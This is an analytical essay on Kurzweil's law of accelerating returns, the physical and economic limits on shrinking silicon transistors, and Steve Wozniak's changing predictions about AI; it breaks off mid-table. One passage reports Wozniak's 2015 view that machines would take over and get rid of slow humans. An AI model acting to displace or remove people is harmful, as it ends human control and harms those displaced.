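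Pressure to improve a technology can also fail, as it did with clock speed. Every processor maker had a strong reason to raise clock speeds after 2004, but none restored the old rate of growth. Kurzweil could reply that clock speed is only one way to increase compute per dollar, and that manufacturers turned to multiple cores. But the yearly gains of the fastest processors fell by more than half, so ordinary programs sped up more slowly with multiple cores than they had with rising clock speeds.

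Kurzweil proposed three-dimensional molecular computing as the sixth paradigm. He argued that chips are flat, while the brain gets its power by arranging slow components in three dimensions. His leading candidate in 1999 was the carbon nanotube, a cylinder of carbon atoms that laboratories had already made into working circuits. He estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. His other candidates included three-dimensional silicon chips and computing with light, DNA or quantum states. In 2006 he saw the growing research on such devices as evidence of the predicted pressure.

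A list of possible successor technologies is weaker evidence than a product already in use. Transistors were in commercial use when computer makers needed them, but no manufacturer in 2001 could mass-produce a nanotube processor. Stacking circuits also creates a heat problem that earlier changes of technology did not. Doubling the number of active layers doubles the heat produced on the same area, and heat had already stopped clock speeds from rising. The brain avoids this problem partly because its connections are slow, each performing about 200 calculations per second.

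Three-dimensional chips also make Kurzweil's paradigms harder to tell apart. He equated Moore's Law with shrinking on a flat chip, but Moore counted components per chip. A manufacturer that stacks ordinary silicon transistors can keep doubling that number without shrinking anything. Stacking could therefore count as Kurzweil's sixth paradigm or, by Moore's measure, as a continuation of the fifth.

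### S-curves within a larger S-curve

A succession of paradigms does not by itself produce exponential growth. Suppose each new paradigm raises compute per dollar a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, before it levels off. If a new one arrives every ten years, compute per dollar doubles every year on average. If the intervals instead lengthen from 10 years to 20 and then 40, the doubling time lengthens from one year to two and then four, so growth slows even though each paradigm is replaced.

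The physicist Theodore Modis, who specialises in forecasting with S-curves, disputed Kurzweil's claim of continued exponential growth. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) he argued that natural growth follows a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, which is exponential only in its early part. On this view, the series of paradigms is one large S-curve.

The logistic curve is

$$x(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-r(t-m)}},$$

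where $L$ is the ceiling, $r$ the early growth rate and $m$ the time at which growth is halfway to the ceiling. Long before $m$ it almost equals the exponential $L\,e^{r(t-m)}$. Dividing one by the other shows that the logistic falls below the exponential by exactly the fraction $x/L$. When the quantity has reached 10 percent of its ceiling, it is 10 percent below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50 percent below, or one doubling behind.

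A gap of 10 percent is smaller than the dots on a chart covering 14 powers of ten, so Kurzweil's data could not have revealed even a ceiling only ten times higher than the best machine of 2001. Modis's curve has a related weakness, because it assumes a ceiling and the early data do not show where that ceiling lies.

Kurzweil wrote that matter and energy can support only a limited amount of computation, but that by his models this limit would not matter until after the twenty-first century. The disagreement is therefore about how high the limit is. Extrapolating a trend can't settle that question, which depends on physics and on what engineers can afford to build.

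### The mechanism Kurzweil proposed

The IEEE Spectrum article *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* criticizes Kurzweil for meeting every technical doubt by pointing to Moore's Law and the acceleration of technology. This criticism is fair for some of his forecasts, since a trend can't be evidence for its own continuation. But Kurzweil also proposed a mechanism for continued growth and put it into equations.

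His model has two main quantities. $V$ is the power of computers per unit of cost, and $W$ is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, $V = c_1 W$, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power available, $dW/dt = c_2 V$. Combining the two gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_1 c_2 W, \qquad W(t) = W_0\,e^{c_1 c_2 t}.$$

This is ordinary exponential growth, because as people learn more, they build better computers, which help them learn faster. Kurzweil considered the first assumption cautious because innovations multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit doubles speed and a better processor design doubles it again, the computer runs four times as fast.

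To get faster growth he added spending. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, has the spending on computation, $N$, growing exponentially as well. Knowledge then grows in proportion to $N$ times $V$. If $N = N_0 e^{gt}$, the solution is

$$W(t) = W_0 \exp\!\left[\frac{c_1 c_2 N_0}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right)\right],$$

which is a true double exponential. The formula printed in the 2001 essay was not, because its exponent grows only with the square of time.

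These equations describe a possible mechanism, but the exponential depends on an assumption Kurzweil did not test, that each doubling of computing power doubles the rate at which people learn to build better computers. If the rate instead grows as $W^p$, growth is exponential only if $p$ is exactly 1. If $p$ is 1/2, quadrupling computing power only doubles the rate of learning, so knowledge grows with the square of time and each doubling takes longer than the last. If $p$ is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, which is impossible.

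If $p$ is less than 1, knowledge can still grow exponentially as long as spending does. When spending grows at a rate $g$, knowledge eventually grows at the rate $g/(1-p)$, which is twice spending's growth rate if $p$ is 1/2. Compute per dollar can then double regularly for decades, as it does in Kurzweil's chart, but only while people keep spending more each year.

The history of chips suggests that increased spending drove much of this growth. In 1979 Moore estimated that design costs were doubling every two years, and Tuomi noted that the price of a new factory had grown roughly exponentially to $2 billion by 2002. These figures suggest that each generation was harder to achieve than the last, though they do not measure $p$. They also point to a limit on spending growth. An industry that makes up 2 percent of an economy and grows by 10 percent a year, while the whole economy grows by 3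 percent, would equal the whole economy after about 60 years.

Kurzweil anticipated a similar objection about resources. He granted that rabbits in a new habitat multiply only until they run out of food and space, but he argued that technology draws on two relatively unbounded resources. One is the growing stock of tools, such as chip-design software, and the other is the variety of the surrounding world. He repeated the second point in his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), stressing that an evolutionary process is not a closed system. Neither of these resources is the money that his own double exponential requires in growing amounts.

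Tuomi also wrote that new uses for chips had several times revived demand when it was weak. Calculators did this first, followed by the IBM personal computer in the mid-1980s and the World Wide Web in the mid-1990s. People outside the chip industry created much of this demand, and nothing guaranteed that it would arrive in time. Kurzweil can count such changes in the market as part of the variety that technology draws on, but if every lucky revival counts as part of the law, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

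### Faster progress and the complexity brake

Kurzweil extended the law from computers to progress in general. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He reached this figure by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate grows continuously instead, the total is about 15,000 years. The difference hardly matters, because progress has no unit of measurement and no one can check either figure.

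*Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, a critical appendix on the historian Michael Bess's website, tries to show that the idea leads to an absurd result. It starts with a doubling that takes 14 years, followed by one that takes seven, and assumes that each further doubling takes half as long as the one before. After about 27 years, a doubling would take some eight hours. That would be absurd, but it does not follow from a rate of progress that doubles every decade. At that pace, successive blocks of 20 years' worth of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The second interval is about half the first, but the later ones shrink more slowly. In Kurzweil's formula for computers, the doubling time shrinks even more slowly, taking about 57 years to halve. His essay also states that growth rates remain finite.

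He nevertheless expects progress to become so fast that it breaks with all earlier history, an event he calls the Singularity and places in 2045. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claims that the law of accelerating returns makes this event inevitable. That claim goes far beyond what his chart could support, even if every point were exact.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to the larger claim. They wrote that Kurzweil's law is an assertion about how past progress predicts future progress, not a physical law, and that such laws can stop working. They also argued that matching human intelligence requires software based on a scientific understanding of the mind, as well as faster hardware. They said that a "complexity brake" slows progress towards that understanding, because the more researchers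 learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. In terms of Kurzweil's equations, Allen and Greaves were saying that $p$ is less than 1.

Kurzweil answered Allen within weeks in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that Allen had confused a single paradigm with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes could be shrunk only so far, but transistors then continued the growth of computing. He also denied that a law must be a basic law of physics to be reliable. No one can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the gas as a whole. On the complexity of the brain, he pointed out that the genome contains far too little information to specify every connection separately, so much of the brain's structure must repeat.

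Kurzweil's reply about vacuum tubes is fair, but it makes his argument depend again on the few times one computing technology has replaced another. His comparison with a gas is weaker, because a gas has an enormous number of molecules and physicists can repeat the experiment as often as they like, while computing has had a few dozen important companies and only one history. His genome argument is about how hard it is to understand the brain, and it gives no reason for compute per dollar to keep doubling.

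Moore did not share Kurzweil's confidence in unending growth. He titled a 2003 lecture *No Exponential Is Forever*, but added in the subtitle that "forever" can be delayed. According to Tuomi, he expected factory costs to limit chip complexity before physics did. Kurzweil would reply that such a limit ends only one paradigm, but a new paradigm also needs factories, which someone must pay for before it earns any money.

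## The case that shrinking was ending, 2012 to 2016

Moore, Kurzweil and Wozniak all expected silicon transistors to stop shrinking eventually. Between 2012 and 2016, many engineers concluded that this would happen soon, partly because transistors had become so small that single atoms mattered, and partly because each new generation of chips cost more to develop and make.

Neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal sit about 0.235 nanometres apart. In *Double, double, toil and trouble*, a 2016 report for The Economist, Cross put a transistor in Intel's latest processors at around 100 atoms across. Shrinking transistors from 100 atoms across to one would divide their area by 10,000, which allows 13 doublings in the number that fit on a chip, or about 27 years at Moore's pace, but no one expects to sell transistors that small. If they stop working at about 5 nanometres, or some 20 atoms, shrinking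 could provide only four or five more doublings.

These sums leave out the space between transistors. In Intel's 14-nanometre process, neighbouring gates were 70 nanometres apart, more than three times the length of a channel, so engineers could still raise the density by shrinking contacts and gaps. "14 nanometres" is only the name of the process node and matches neither the gate spacing nor the channel length. IEEE's *Moore Bent Not Broken*, a set of slides from about 2022, extends the node names towards 0.2 nanometres, the size of a silicon atom, and places the end of Moore's Law there. But because the names are only labels, the date at which they reach 0.2 has no physical meaning.

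### Tunnelling

A transistor's gate acts on the channel through a thin insulating layer, which for decades was silicon dioxide. Dennard's rule requires this layer to get thinner along with everything else, and by about 2005 it was down to 1.2 nanometres. Electrons can cross so thin a barrier without having the energy to climb over it, an effect of quantum mechanics that physicists call tunnelling. The current falls exponentially with the thickness $d$ of the layer:

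$$I_{\text{tunnel}} \propto e^{-2\alpha d}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sqrt{2m\phi}}{\hbar}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the energy barrier, $m$ the effective mass of an electron in the insulator and $\hbar$ the reduced Planck constant. For silicon dioxide, $2\alpha$ is about 11 per nanometre. Thinning the insulator by 0.2 nanometres, less than the distance between two silicon atoms, therefore raises the leakage about tenfold.

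Engineers got round this by changing the insulating material. The gate's control depends on its capacitance, which is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant divided by its thickness. Hafnium oxide has a dielectric constant of about 20, compared with 3.9 for silicon dioxide, so a layer about five times as thick gives the gate the same control. Chip makers adopted such "high-k" insulators in 2007 (this k is the dielectric constant, not Dennard's scaling factor).

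Changing the insulator again would bring a smaller gain. *More Moore* (2015), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's joint forecast, warned of diminishing returns from materials with dielectric constants above 30. One reason is that a film of silicon dioxide remains beneath the new insulator, because removing it creates defects that slow electrons down. If the film is 0.5 nanometres thick and lies under 2 nanometres of hafnium oxide, the two layers together act like 0.89 nanometres of silicon dioxide. Replacing the hafnium oxide with the same thickness of a material with twice its dielectric constant would reduce that only to 0.70 nanometres.

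Short channels also leak. When the two ends of the channel are only about 20 nanometres apart, the voltage at the far end weakens the gate's control, and some current flows even when the transistor should be off. In 2012 Intel began selling chips with "finFETs", transistors whose channel stands up from the surface like a fin, with the gate wrapped around three of its sides. Cross credits them with raising speed by 37 percent and halving power use, although designers have to trade one against the other. In later designs the gate surrounds the channel completely. When the channel is only around 5 nanometres long, electrons also start to tunnel straight from one end to the other, and a better gate does much less to prevent that.

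### Random variation

Manufacturers traditionally set a transistor's threshold voltage by adding impurity atoms, called dopants. They can control how many atoms land in a channel on average, but not the exact number in each channel. If the average is $n$, the actual number typically differs from it by about $\sqrt{n}$. That difference is 1 percent for 10,000 atoms, 10 percent for 100 and 20 percent for 25.

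The few transistors with unusually few or many dopant atoms cause most of the trouble. In a chip with a billion transistors and an average of 100 dopant atoms in each, about a dozen transistors will have fewer than 50. Designers have to choose a supply voltage high enough for the worst transistors to work. ITRS expected this variation to matter especially below about 0.6 volts, which made it another obstacle to lowering the voltage. Jim Greer of Ireland's Tyndall Institute told Cross that one or two misplaced atoms would soon be enough to change a transistor's behaviour drastically.

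FinFETs helped here too. The gate controls a thin fin so well that the channel needs few dopants, and engineers can set the threshold by choosing the gate's metal. But then the silicon has to be very even in thickness. ITRS projected layers thinner than 2 nanometres for the years after 2023. Two nanometres is about eight atoms, so one extra layer of atoms would be an error of roughly 12 percent.

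### Wires

Thinner wires have more resistance, as Dennard's group pointed out in 1974. Below about 40 nanometres the metal itself also conducts less well, because an electron in copper travels about that far between collisions, and in a narrower wire it hits the walls more often. Copper wires also need a lining to stop copper atoms from spreading into the surrounding insulator. A lining 2.5 nanometres thick on each side takes up a quarter of the width of a 20-nanometre wire and half the width of a 10-nanometre one.

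Strong currents in thin wires also cause electromigration, in which moving electrons push metal atoms along until the wire breaks. Manufacturers had already replaced aluminium with copper and put insulators with a lower dielectric constant between the wires, which reduces the charge each signal has to move. These insulators are weaker and conduct heat poorly, and porous ones can trap moisture that corrodes the metal. IRDS's *More Moore* (2016), a chapter of the roadmap that succeeded ITRS, considered metals other than copper. These were expected to reduce electromigration, but their resistance also rose steeply as wires narrowed.

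Resistance in the connections to the transistor was already slowing it considerably. ITRS estimated that this resistance reduced the current by a third from its ideal value, and expected that even keeping the loss to a third would become difficult.

### The wavelength of light

Manufacturers print circuit patterns by projecting light through a lens onto a light-sensitive coating. The smallest distance between the centres of neighbouring lines that one exposure can print is

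$$p_{\min} = \frac{\lambda}{2\,\mathrm{NA}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. In the 2000s the industry settled on ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres. Putting water between the lens and the wafer raised the aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. The table gives the theoretical limits, and factories stay somewhat above them.

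| Method | Closest line spacing |
|---|---|
| 193 nm light in air | 104 nm |
| 193 nm light through water | 71 nm |
| The same with double patterning | 36 nm |
| The same with quadruple patterning | 18 nm |
| Extreme-ultraviolet light, 13.5 nm | 20 nm |

Double patterning gets past the limit by printing half of the lines first and the other half in the gaps. Another version coats the sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two thin lines in its place. Badaroglu (2015), in *More Moore*, a set of slides for an ITRS meeting, listed double, triple and quadruple patterning among the options for nodes down to 5 nanometres. These methods let the old light print far finer lines than its wavelength suggests, but each extra pass adds cost, time and another chance of misalignment.

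Printing with extreme-ultraviolet light takes fewer passes, but air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70 percent of the light, so only about 2 percent is left after eleven reflections. Building a bright enough source took years longer than planned. Manufacturers were still waiting for one in 2013 and began using extreme-ultraviolet light in volume production only around 2019.

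### Factories and researchers

None of these obstacles had stopped the industry, but getting round them cost money. ITRS defined a worthwhile generation as one that halves a chip's area while raising the cost of processing a wafer by less than 25 percent. The chip then costs less than 62.5 percent (0.5 × 1.25) of what it did before.

Handel Jones, who runs a consulting firm, told Cross that a factory for the most advanced processors cost about $7 billion, compared with the $2 billion Tuomi gave for 2002. He expected the cost to exceed $16 billion by the 5-nanometre node. An industry can afford this if its sales grow as fast, but Intel's revenue of $55.4 billion in 2015 was only 2 percent higher than in 2011. The analyst Linley Gwennap concluded that Moore's Law was already over in economic terms. Intel's revenue is a poor guide to the whole industry, however, because smartphones had outsold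 conventional PCs since 2011 and most of their chips came from other companies.

High fixed costs drove companies out. Communications of the ACM counted four major manufacturers (Intel, TSMC, GlobalFoundries and Samsung), down from nearly two dozen twenty years earlier. GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make smaller transistors in 2018. The remaining companies can spread the cost of a factory over more chips, so progress need not slow, but fewer companies are left to try a different approach when one of them gets stuck.

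Research costs rose too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many "effective" researchers as in the early 1970s, a number they calculated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported that research productivity was falling by 6.8 percent a year, so the number of researchers had to double about every ten years to keep density growing at about the same rate.

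This gives a rough value for the exponent $p$ in Kurzweil's feedback. If $p$ is below 1 and effort grows at the rate $g$, growth settles at $g/(1-p)$. Effort grew by 6.8 percent a year and density by about 35 percent, so $p$ is about 0.8. On this model, if the industry had stopped adding researchers, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to about 3.4 after ten years and 4.7 after twenty. The estimate assumes that a single exponent fits four decades, and it concerns density, while Kurzweil's forecasts are about compute per dollar. But it supports the suspicion that the growth depended on ever greater spending.

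Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the study, found the result unsurprising. After some 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling was a far bigger step than the first, and economists had no reason to treat exponential growth as normal. That is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it doesn't improve the outlook for Moore's Law, because if exponential growth is not normal, the industry has to spend more and more to keep it going.

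### Colwell, Intel and the roadmap

Robert Colwell had helped design Intel's Pentium processors and in 2013 directed the microelectronics office of DARPA, the US military's research agency. That August he told a chip designers' conference that Moore's Law could be called dead in 2020 at the earliest, at the 7-nanometre node, though he could be persuaded that the date would be 2022. Merritt wrote in *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says* (2013) that few people had made such a prediction so convincingly.

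Colwell thought physics would rule out 1 nanometre, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Lapsing Moore law opens up opportunity chip design*, but he expected money to run out first. Colwell (2013) estimated in his slides, *The Chip Design Game at the End of Moore's Law*, that clock speeds had risen 3,500-fold between 1980 and 2010, while better processor design had added a factor of perhaps 50. If silicon stopped improving, designers would have to persuade customers to buy new chips that were only about 10 percent better. His split overstates silicon's contribution, because designers also raised clock speeds by dividing instructions into shorter steps. Still, much of the designers' success plainly depended on better transistors.

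Colwell also quoted and rejected the claim that Moore's Law should never stop because, as long as there was demand, builders would find other ways to make computers faster. That claim is close to Kurzweil's argument. Colwell agreed that other ways existed, and listed stacked chips, better cooling, new kinds of switch and special-purpose designs. But he doubted that they would come as easily or as regularly as smaller transistors had.

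Intel's schedule then began to slip. Its first 14-nanometre processors arrived in 2014, nearly a year late, and it postponed its 10-nanometre chips from 2016 to 2017. Borwein and Bailey (2015), in *Moore's Law is 50 years old but will it continue?*, quoted Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, as saying that the interval between the last two generations was closer to two and a half years than two. Doubling every two and a half years instead of every two cuts the growth over ten years from 32-fold to 16-fold. Krzanich said Intel would try to get back to two years, but it didn't ship 10-nanometre processors in large numbers until 2019.

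People took the delays seriously because Intel had led the industry for decades and had reason to play them down. The delays are weaker evidence of a physical limit, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, was producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018 with a transistor density similar to that of Intel's delayed chips. This suggests that some of the causes were specific to Intel.

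Other insiders were as pessimistic as Colwell. Guha (2015), who directed physical sciences at IBM, wrote in *Moore's Law turns 50, but will it soon cease to exist?* that the law would almost certainly fail within ten years, because transistors would be only a few atoms in size.

The industry's roadmap had helped keep the doubling regular. Since the early 1990s it had set out what each generation would require, so makers of machines, materials and chips could be ready at the same time. Waldrop's *The chips are down for Moore's law* (Nature, February 2016) reported that the industry would soon abandon its pursuit of the law. According to Futurism's *The Semiconductor Industry Is Anticipating The End of Moore's Law*, the roadmap's organisers had decided this in 2014. Semiconductor Digest explained that cooperation had also become less attractive to the few companies left, since each had its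 own secret roadmap.

The last edition of the old roadmap came out in the summer of 2016, and journalists read it in opposite ways. MIT Technology Review took it as an admission that Moore's Law was ending, because it would no longer pay to make transistors smaller after 2021. HPCwire pointed out that the report insisted the law would continue and criticised the press for announcing its end every five to ten years. According to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016), the roadmap forecast that transistors would stop shrinking, but that manufacturers could probably keep raising density by layering them vertically. The chapter on transistors even kept the goal of halving a circuit's area every two to three years. The roadmap therefore forecast an end to the main method of sustaining Moore's Law, but left open whether the number of components, which is what Moore's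 own law described, would keep doubling.

The forecast had changed quickly, too. Only one edition earlier, in 2013, the same roadmap had expected gates to go on getting shorter.

### The failed obituaries

In 1999 the physicist Michio Kaku predicted that a "Point One barrier", at feature sizes of 0.1 micrometres (100 nanometres), would soon halt progress. Borwein and Bailey wrote that the industry easily passed it. By 2015 Intel was selling 14-nanometre chips, and IBM had shown a 7-nanometre one. 3D InCites reported that in 2012 Kaku gave the law ten more years at most because of heat and leakage. Intel's Mark Bohr liked to say that the end was always ten years away, a remark Colwell listed in his slides under "Partial Truths".

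The barrier of 1999 roughly coincided with a real limit on clock speeds. Intel introduced its 90-nanometre Pentium 4 in 2004, the year it gave up on 4 gigahertz. Transistors kept shrinking past Kaku's limit, but a prediction that only clock speeds would stop rising near it would have been right.

The failed forecasts are good evidence against arguing that progress will stop just because the forecaster knows of no way around an obstacle. In 1999 no factory was producing processors with high-k insulators or fins. Intel's *Moore's Law Continues to Inspire Innovation at DARPA ERI* quotes a 2017 remark in which Moore credited engineers with getting past roadblocks that had looked like the end of scaling.

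The failed forecasts rule out only the dates that have passed, so they can't show that shrinking has no end. Someone who believes it will stop in 2025 and someone who believes it will never stop would both expect every forecast of an end before 2015 to fail, so the failures give no reason to prefer either belief. The number of failed forecasts also depends on how many people chose to make one.

The obstacles of 2016 were also different from the one in 1999. Kaku's 100 nanometres is more than 400 silicon atoms, which left plenty of room to shrink, while the transistors of 2016 were about 100 atoms across. Engineers had also used up some of their solutions. A gate that already surrounds the channel can't cover any more sides, and a fin eight atoms thick can be made thinner only a few more times.

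Optimists had a poor record too. Marc Snir, a supercomputing expert at Argonne National Laboratory, told Cross that the industry's roadmap had been too optimistic for a decade, with promised innovations arriving years late or not at all. Many forecasts on both sides failed, while the doubling continued, but more slowly.

Performance data partly support the pessimists' timing. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) analysed SPEC test results for processors sold since the late 1990s. The speed at which processors ran a single task improved more slowly after about 2005, when clock speeds stalled. The amount of work a processor could do on many tasks at once kept growing at its earlier rate until around 2015, then slowed.

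## Wozniak's argument, 2015 to today

In 2015 and 2016 Steve Wozniak predicted that computers would not outthink people, basing this on engineers' doubts that transistors could keep shrinking. Since then his reasons have changed more than his conclusion.

### From fear to reassurance

In March 2015 Wozniak told the Australian Financial Review that he had long dismissed forecasts like Kurzweil's but now saw them coming true. The blog Afflictor reprinted the passage, in which he says that computers will take over from humans, "no question". He expected machines to think faster than people and to get rid of the slow humans so that companies would run more efficiently. The newspaper reported, in its own words, that he thought the likely end of Moore's Law could prevent this.

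Three months later, Wozniak had got over his fear for a different reason. Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, reported from a technology conference in Austin that he expected robots to treat people much as people treat dogs. He thought they would be intelligent enough to know they had to preserve nature, which includes humans. He also thought machines would need hundreds of years to become able to take charge. This reassurance assumes that machines will eventually outthink people, and it does not rely on Moore's Law.

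The claim that computers will never become smarter than humans appeared in June 2016, when Wozniak spoke at a Salesforce conference in San Francisco. "We're at the end of Moore's Law," he said, according to a CNET report reproduced as MacSurfer's *Apple's Siri can't even understand Woz*. The claim itself, and the reason given for it, that processors can't get much better, are the reporter's paraphrase. Reisinger (2016), in *Here's What Woz Thinks Is Apple's Most Important Product Ever*, covered the same talk but relied on CNET and left out Moore's Law, so his article doesn't independently confirm the report.

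Business Insider's *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says he's not concerned about AI anymore*, from October 2016, gives Wozniak's two reasons for changing his mind. He said that Moore's Law would not make machines "smart enough to think really the way a human does", and that machines lacked the intuition to ask themselves what to do next. He added that if machines did become independent thinkers, they would be partners of humans.

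Wozniak and Kurzweil made their contrasting statements separately. In 2015 Wozniak said he had come to accept Kurzweil's forecasts. His 2016 argument contradicts those forecasts, but he did not address Kurzweil's reply that a new technology will take over from silicon.

### His remarks since 2018

Mike Moore's TechRadar report *Steve Wozniak* covers a 2018 software conference in Orlando, where Wozniak said machines could take over only if they all communicated with each other, which he said wasn't going to happen. He also said the brain works differently from a computer. Engineers could feed an AI system thousands of pictures of dogs, he said, and it still couldn't tell a real dog from one on a poster, which a one-year-old can do. At a Samsung event from about the same time, covered in IEEE Spectrum's *Apple Cofounder Steve Wozniak on Smart Watches, Motivating Engineers, Siri, and More*,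 he objected to the word "intelligence" because nobody knows how the brain is structured. He also said computers had "not a prayer" of taking over from mankind.

Wozniak returned to the subject on CNBC in February 2023. MacDailyNews' *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak on Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying he was once convinced that computers would have emotions and feelings by a certain date, but had then changed his mind. He said people would program machines to solve individual problems, "but not the whole life".

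A month later he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI. He was worried about what people would do with it. *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says a human needs to be held responsible* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he told the BBC in May that AI would help "bad actors" deceive others about who they are. That worry is compatible with his belief that humans stay in control, since people who use AI to deceive others are still controlling it.

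Another signature is harder to reconcile with his scepticism. In October 2025 he joined more than 800 public figures in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, as Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* reported. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. Someone certain that computers can't become smarter than people would have little reason to ban it, though someone who merely thinks it unlikely might still want the ban, given what is at stake.

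His 2026 interviews fit the second description. CNN interviewed him in March for Apple's fiftieth anniversary and asked whether AI could get better and replace humans. In Gizmodo's *'I Don't Use AI Much'*, he answers that all things get better, but that he sees no sign that anyone understands the brain well enough to make a machine that has emotions and cares about things. "You can't say something can't happen," he added. Tom's Guide's *'I am not a fan of AI'* (2026) dates the interview to 23 March.

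Wozniak's complaints about current AI that month came from light use. *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak admits he's 'disappointed a lot' by AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as saying he hardly uses it and finds its writing "too dry and too perfect". In Fox Business' *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak says he's 'not a fan' of AI*, he objects that AI systems often miss the question and give broad information instead. His impressions from a few tries don't measure what the systems can do.

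In May he told graduates in Michigan that they all had AI, "actual intelligence", and drew applause, according to PC Gamer's *Apple legend Steve Wozniak makes history again* (2026). Slashdot's *Steve Wozniak Tells Graduates They All Have 'AI'* (2026) excerpts the same speech, in which he described AI as one attempt to "duplicate a routine a trillion times" and have it work like a brain. On 29 September he suggested on X that AI would replace humans because people who fall in love with chatbots can't have children with them. Exame's *Para cofundador da Apple, falta de filhos (e não de empregos)* (2026) notes that he marked the post as possible humour.

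The reports of these later remarks do not mention Moore's Law. This doesn't prove that he gave up the argument, because television interviews are short and hosts choose the questions. But CNN's question about whether AI could replace humans gave him a clear opportunity to make it, and he talked about the brain instead.

### The hardware argument, step by step

Quartz gave the fullest version of the argument in its article on the 2015 interview. Its steps, joined to the conclusion of 2016, are:

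1. Silicon transistors are approaching the size of an atom and can't shrink much further.
2. No replacement for them is ready. Quantum computing, the candidate Quartz names, does not yet work well enough.
3. Processors will therefore stop getting faster.
4. A machine needs faster processors than that to think as well as a human.
5. Machines will therefore not outthink people.

The first step is broadly right, although transistors in 2015 were still about 100 atoms across. The second is weaker, because a replacement that isn't ready today may be ready in time. Wozniak himself gave a good example. He told the Samsung audience that as a young radio amateur he had been sure the comic-strip detective Dick Tracy's two-way wristwatch was impossible, because a radio needed vacuum tubes. He told the story to show how badly he predicts the future, and in the same talk he called the smart watch his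 favourite device. Kurzweil uses vacuum tubes to make the same point about computers.

The third step does not follow from the first two, because designers can also get more speed by arranging the same transistors differently. Wozniak evidently knew this. MacSurfer reported that when he was asked in June 2016 what he would work on if he were starting a company, his answers included processors with a different architecture.

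The dates also weaken Wozniak's argument. Quartz describes Moore's Law as a doubling of processing speed about every two years. In that sense the law had ended a decade before the interview, when gains in processor speed slowed. Yet Wozniak decided that Kurzweil's predictions were coming true towards the end of this slow period. If AI could advance enough to convince him while processors fell so far behind schedule, a further slowdown was weak grounds for expecting AI to stall.

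### How much computing a mind needs

Wozniak's argument depends mostly on its fourth step, for which he never gave a figure. A halt in chip speeds would keep machines below human level only if it came before chips had the computing power that human thought requires.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection to estimate that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. China's Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer in March 2015, performed about 3.4 × 10^16. If Kurzweil's estimate was right, a machine with the raw speed of a human brain already existed when Wozniak gave the interview. Nobody claimed that Tianhe-2 could think, so it would have lacked suitable software more than speed. But estimates of the brain's capacity differ by factors of a hundred or more, and Kurzweil's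 may be much too low.

A simple formula separates the ways in which the computing available to an AI system can grow. Let $n$ be the number of chips, $s$ the operations per second that each performs, and $a$ the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the operations a task needs. The effective computing power is then

$$E = n \cdot s \cdot a.$$

Even a complete halt in chip progress would hold only $s$ constant. In 2015, Quartz raised the possibility of increasing $n$ when it ended its article by warning that robots might offload their brains to the cloud. A robot that sends its problems to a data centre can use thousands of processors, so it is no longer limited by the speed of a single one.

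This route costs money, however. If each chip stays the same, doubling the computing power means buying twice as many chips and using twice as much electricity. Ten years of doubling every two years would multiply both by 32. Under Moore's Law, the same increase had come from chips that cost about the same to make. Wozniak's argument is therefore a better reason to expect slower progress than to expect a ceiling. Afflictor made this objection when it reprinted the interview, arguing that the end of Moore's Law would probably slow progress without ending it.

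### Better algorithms on the same chips

The game of Go shows how much $a$ can change. In March 2016, three months before the Salesforce talk, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using 48 of Google's AI accelerators. The next year DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which beat that version 100 games to none while running on four accelerators, though it took a lot of computing to train.

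Researchers have also measured such gains across whole fields. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI studied how much computation it took to train a program to recognise objects in photographs as accurately as AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. By 2019 the best methods needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Chips that doubled their computing power every two years would have become only about 11 times as powerful over the same seven years.

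Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table shows the effect of each rate over ten years if the hardware did not improve.

| Estimate | Computation needed halves every | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, fast end of the range | 5 months | 17 million-fold |
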